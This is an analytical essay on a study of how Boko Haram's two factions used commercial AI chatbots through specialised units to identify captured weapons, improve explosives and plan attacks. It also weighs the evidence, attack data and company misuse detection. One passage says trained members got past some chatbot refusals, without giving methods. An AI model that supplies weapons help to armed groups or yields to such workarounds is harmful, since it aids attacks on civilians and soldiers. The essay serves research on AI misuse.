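An armed group, unlike a lone attacker, can have its most capable members use AI and pass the answers on to everyone else. Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at Cambridge University, found this arrangement in both factions of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria. Her study, *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI* (July 2026), is the most detailed public account so far of an armed group using AI in its operations.

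### What former Boko Haram members described

Boko Haram turned from a religious movement into an armed one in 2009. UNIDIR's *Boko Haram Mapping an Evolving Armed Constellation* (2024) describes how Boko Haram's leader, Abubakar Shekau, pledged allegiance to Islamic State in 2015, and the movement became Islamic State's West Africa Province (ISWAP). The movement split a year later, and Shekau's faction went back to an older name, usually shortened to JAS. The two factions have operated very differently since.

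Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the two factions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The average of two interviews per person gave her a chance to return to the same events. Interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, ADF reports. Juelich had worked on the group for almost a decade and told France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that it took a lot of trust to get people to talk. People in these roles were well placed to know about AI use, but interviews with 27 people can't show what share of either faction's attacks involved it.

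Accounts of the study differ on when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) gives 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, and France 24 puts the last of them in mid-2025. Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026. Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, says Juelich did the interviews over the year before publication, and that they covered AI use throughout 2024 and as late as mid-2025. The last two accounts both quote Juelich directly and are consistent with each other. The earlier dates in the first two are probably when the events that interviewees described took place. If so, the study covers models that are now one and a half to three years old.

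The interviewees said both factions had set up specialised AI units. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* gives their size as five to 20 people. The units put questions to the models, turned the answers into advice for commanders, and managed accounts and paid subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they passed their questions up the chain of command and received answers back. Former members named six tools: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

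ISWAP learned to use AI from foreign operatives linked to Islamic State, who visited its camps between 2023 and 2025. Between 30 and 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session. A former commander told Juelich that he first saw OpenAI's logo at such a workshop. The trainers also supplied laptops and paid subscriptions, and continued to help afterwards. JAS received training through different jihadist contacts.

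Before an attack, the factions asked AI to identify captured military equipment, help repair weapons and improve explosives. They sought tactical advice from it while fighting, and afterwards they asked it what had gone wrong. The models sometimes refused, but former members described the refusals as manageable, and trained users could get past some of them.

In one case, trenches around army bases were stopping ISWAP's attacks, so its commanders asked AI how motorcycles could jump over them. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died while training and eight made the jump. Another former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." The motorcycle training suggests that fighters still needed a good deal of trial and error after getting AI's advice.

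### Perceived benefit and actual effect

Former members credited AI with larger explosions and better-coordinated attacks. These are perceived benefits, and the study has no comparison with units that lacked AI. HSToday notes that Juelich neither measures how much AI improved the group's capabilities nor claims that it enabled otherwise impossible attacks.

ASIS International quotes a sentence from the study that seems to go further: parallel improvements "enabled complex operations, such as coordinated multi-site drone attacks". In ASIS International's account, the sentence follows an example of how AI might help a group recruit people with aviation knowledge, study airport security and buy drone parts, so it reads more like an illustration of how benefits could add up than a report of something Boko Haram did. ISWAP did carry out four simultaneous drone attacks in October 2025, but that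 was after the period most interviewees described.

The hardest problem is separating AI's effect from that of the other help that arrived with it. The visitors who taught commanders to use chatbots came through the same networks that had long carried weapons skills and drone knowledge between jihadist groups. If a faction's bombs became more powerful after a visit, the improvement may have come from the chatbot or from an experienced visitor. A former member who remembers both could sincerely give AI too much credit.

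Experience is another possible cause. One former fighter said that the group once sent 200 men into an attack and lost 60, and that it then learned from AI that sending 20 sometimes made more sense. Losing almost a third of a force would probably have led many commanders to the same conclusion. AI may have helped them reach it sooner or work out how to coordinate the smaller units. Either would be a real gain, but a smaller one than teaching them the tactic.

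Former members may also have had reasons to exaggerate AI's role. Blaming a machine for a bomb's design can make a person's own part look smaller, and someone who knows that a researcher is interested in AI may overstate its role. However, people from two rival factions, trained by different contacts, described similar units and similar uses, and they are unlikely to have coordinated their accounts. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own work had begun to uncover.

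The factions assigned skilled people to their AI units, which is a sacrifice for a group at war. That is better evidence of their confidence in AI than anything former members said about its benefits. Leaders can still be wrong about what works, as Aum Shinrikyo's were when they spent years on a biological programme that apparently harmed nobody. But a faction that is constantly fighting gets quicker feedback than Aum did, at least about repairs and tactics.

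### Whether attack data show a change

If AI made the factions much more effective, their record in battle might show it. They were doing well in 2025. *Unseen advances quiet offensives* (2025) counted more than 300 incidents by June of that year and at least 16 overrun military bases. The Institute for Security Studies' *Boko Haram's intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence* gives a lower figure of over 200 ISWAP attacks since early 2025, with at least 500 deaths. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* discusses Juelich's findings alongside Nigeria's rise in terrorism deaths, the largest of any country in absolute terms.

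The timing is consistent with an effect of AI, since training began in about 2023 and most of the use that former members described dates from 2024, but it is also consistent with several other explanations. The Institute for Security Studies credits networks of informants. Former fighters told its researchers that a *qaid*, a commander with around 400 fighters, sends men into a community days before an assault to learn about the target. *Caucasian Foreign Fighters Confirmed in ISWAP's Ranks in Nigeria* (Zenn, 2026) describes foreign fighters in ISWAP and a growing exchange of tactics with Islamic State's branch in the Sahel. ISWAP was also acquiring armed drones. Nobody appears to have separated the effect of AI from the effects of these other factors.

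As with the European totals, even a useful improvement could go undetected. If AI raised the share of 300 attacks that achieve their aim from 40% to 44%, the 12 extra successes would be within the usual variation due to chance.

A better comparison is possible within the factions, because some commanders received training in AI before others. Researchers could compare the two sets of commanders before and after the training, using battles won, fighters lost or the size of the attacking force. They would need the earlier figures because leaders presumably chose their better commanders to train first. Suppose that trained commanders win 50% of their battles and untrained ones 35%, a gap of 15 percentage points. If the same two sets won 45% and 33% before the training, the gap was already 12 points. Only the extra three points could be an effect of the training, and the trainers may have taught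 more than AI.

Such a study would require data on who attended which session and who commanded which attack. Former members could supply some of this, but public records of attacks mostly lack it because they are compiled from news reports that seldom identify a local commander.

### A higher ceiling or a lower floor

The Boko Haram conflict has caused about 43,000 deaths, according to ASIS International. The group's factions were killing people on a large scale long before chatbots existed, so AI did not give them the ability to attack. If AI made skilled people more effective, it raised the ceiling on what the group could do, but it lowered the skill floor only where it let less skilled people do work that had required a specialist.

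Most of the evidence suggests that AI makes skilled members more capable rather than lowering the skill floor. The AI units drew their staff from senior operational and technical roles, including bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers, according to CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI*. These are the people best able to ask a precise question and spot a bad answer. Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026) reports Klein's view that AI is a "force multiplier" that strengthens groups' existing capabilities but does not create new forms of terrorism.

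The skill floor could have dropped inside the group in two ways, the clearer of which concerns captured weapons. A unit that seized an unfamiliar weapon once needed someone who knew it, and former members said that AI could fill this gap. The skill needed for that task fell if ordinary fighters did the work by following advice passed down to them. If an experienced gunsmith in the AI unit did it, AI helped an expert handle more kinds of weapons. Both probably happened, but the published accounts don't show how often the fighters did the work correctly.

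AI could also matter when a group loses its specialists. The death of a bomb-maker or other specialist can set a group back, as happened to Islamic State when airstrikes killed the commanders of its drone programme. HSToday points out that a unit with devices, accounts and rules of access is more durable than the knowledge of any one member. A faction that can train a replacement faster with AI needs less expertise to keep operating. This is plausible, but testing it would mean comparing how quickly factions with and without AI recovered from such losses.

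In 2023 and 2024, even an experienced armed group relied on outsiders to provide equipment and teach its commanders to use a chatbot well, so small groups without such contacts would have been at a disadvantage. That barrier has probably shrunk as chatbots have become more familiar and easier to use, but a group would still need people who can judge the answers.

AI can cause more deaths by making capable groups more effective than by lowering the skill floor for beginners. Doubling a beginner's chance of completing a difficult attack from 0.1% to 0.2% adds one success per thousand attempts, while raising an insurgent group's success rate from 40% to 44% adds 40. An insurgency also makes hundreds of attempts a year. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, who wrote the CSIS brief on AI and terrorism, expect AI's effects to be modest but note that small improvements matter when a capable group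 already carries out many attacks.

The same factions would be close to beginners with chemical and biological weapons. Some former members told Juelich that the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, and some were open to them. Neither faction has acquired any, and the study describes the group's use of AI as conventional. Juelich treats the enthusiasm as a warning. It shows some willingness, which such an attack requires, but it shows little about whether AI could supply the missing ability.

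*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that close ties to local people limit a group's willingness to kill indiscriminately, because the group can lose recruits, resources and legitimacy by doing so. Boko Haram's commanders, for example, depend on relatives and friends for intelligence and could lose this help. The movement has still killed many civilians, so the constraint is far from absolute. It should be stronger for a weapon that spreads beyond its target than for a bomb.

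### Whether violent groups are cautious adopters

Juelich says that terrorist groups have adopted AI faster and more systematically than analysts thought. The older view is that such groups are slow to change. Byman and Subrahmanian say groups prefer familiar weapons because innovation is risky and difficult. A new type of bomb that fails wastes scarce money and embarrasses the group. Testing exposes its members to surveillance, and few of them are scientists or engineers.

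Byman and Subrahmanian give examples of armed groups borrowing technology that others had already proven. Islamic State used ordinary social media more aggressively than most governments did, largely because of its younger members. The Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba used a drone in 2023 to drop one of its members into Punjab. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to spread the same way, through commercial and freely available models, with a "cumulative rather than revolutionary" result.

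Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke also question the more alarming predictions, in an essay on Islamic State and the limits of the "pandemonium narrative". They still call AI a dangerous tool in terrorists' hands, regard its misuse as inevitable and point out that analysts have warned of misuse since at least 2018. Their disagreement with Juelich is therefore about how far and how fast AI changes what groups can do.

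Evidence that groups use AI mainly for propaganda is weaker than it looks, because groups publish their propaganda but hide their planning. Researchers who study online material will therefore find mostly propaganda, whatever the true balance is. In June 2025, GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, described African terrorist groups' use of AI as "emerging, with little sophistication". Its example from ISWAP was editing videos and written messages. If Juelich's interviewees are right, ISWAP had by then been receiving operational training for about two years.

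That timing is the best evidence against the cautious view. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and foreign trainers were teaching ISWAP to use AI in about 2023. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* quotes Juelich as saying that the factions had "really institutionalised" AI use, beyond the interest of a few commanders. The group also evidently continued its motorcycle training after men had died, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of failure.

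Much of the rest fits the cautious view. The factions used products that anyone could buy, learned them from an allied group that had already tried them, and applied them to the guns, bombs and raids they already knew. Asking a chatbot a question is also much less risky than building a new weapon, because a group can ignore a poor answer. Groups can therefore start consulting AI quickly even if they are slow to change their methods. If so, Byman and Subrahmanian were wrong about how soon groups would use AI in operations, but may be right about the kind of attacks that follow.

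Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* notes that digital technology from the 1990s allowed loose networks to replace closely knit organisations. The leaders of Boko Haram's factions, by contrast, kept AI to themselves, which made fighters more dependent on their superiors. Leaders may find this control harder to maintain as phones and cheap models spread.

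It is uncertain how typical Boko Haram is. Juelich infers that similar training has probably reached other Islamic State branches, because the group shares technical skills across its network. That inference is reasonable, but it covers only one network. Byman and Subrahmanian mention AI courses that Islamic State's Afghan branch has reportedly run since 2023 for its propaganda arm. DW reports that researchers believe JNIM, the al-Qaeda affiliate in the Sahel, used AI to help modify drones. It also cites two analysts who found extremists on Telegram discussing AI and sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Many of these people are sympathisers, and sharing subscriptions doesn't suggest a well-funded programme.

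### What AI companies see in their own accounts

Companies that run chatbots have records of what users asked, what answers they got and when, which interviews can't provide. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models describes weapons work by actors in Yemen and five cases of scientists whose research could have supported biological weapons.

In such cases, a company observes a conversation and has to infer who the user is, what they intend and whether anyone acted on the answer. A scientist's use of Claude is not evidence of a link to an armed group, and a location in Yemen does not establish which group, if any, a user belongs to. Yemen has government forces, southern separatists and an al-Qaeda branch, as well as the Houthis, who carried out more of the recorded drone attacks by non-state groups than anyone else and may be the first group commentators think of. If the users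 worked for the Houthis, the case would be another example of AI helping a group that already had weapons, engineers and a state sponsor.

Each company also sees only the part of a group's AI use that involves its own tools. If Boko Haram's units had divided their questions equally among the six tools that former members named, each company would have seen about 17% of them. Many of those questions, such as ones about vehicle repair or logistics, would have looked harmless. A company might therefore have found nothing suspicious even though an armed group was using its tool.

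Anthropic decides which cases to publish and may have good reasons to withhold some, such as a police investigation, so the published cases cannot be used to estimate how common misuse is. A rise in their number would also be hard to interpret. If 50 groups misused a model each year and the company's detection rate improved from 10% to 20%, it would find ten cases instead of five, even though misuse had not increased.

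OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it can disable accounts, block related ones and work with law enforcement, and Anthropic described automated safeguards and teams that look for threats. ASIS International reports that companies say their safeguards have improved considerably since the period Juelich studied, but ASIS doubts this. Juelich recommends that companies test safeguards against trained groups that share what they learn and make repeated attempts. Most published refusal tests use single questions, so they represent use by a curious individual better than use by a unit of 20.

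Steph Guerra, a RAND researcher quoted by ADF, says that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone person with few resources, but that a well-funded group is harder to stop and may respond more to higher costs or a greater risk of being caught. Juelich points out that strong safeguards at one company do little if a group can turn to another company with weaker ones.

Researchers could answer some questions by combining company records with interviews that they could not answer using either source alone. If a former commander described an attack and said when the unit had asked an AI model for advice, a company could look for the conversation, and experts could check the advice against what the group did. Rebecca Hersman has proposed a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could share such information with the intelligence agencies. She told the Washington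 Examiner that without something like it, the evidence remains scattered among organisations.

Even complete company records would not cover the use of open-weight models that groups run on their own computers. Byman and Subrahmanian counted 368,944 text-generation models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing them, in May 2026. Many are variants of one another or too weak to be much use, so the real choice is smaller, but an armed group needs only one good model. Boko Haram's factions mostly seem to have used company chatbots, perhaps because their trainers did. If they switch to open-weight models, investigators will have to rely on captured laptops and on people who leave the group.
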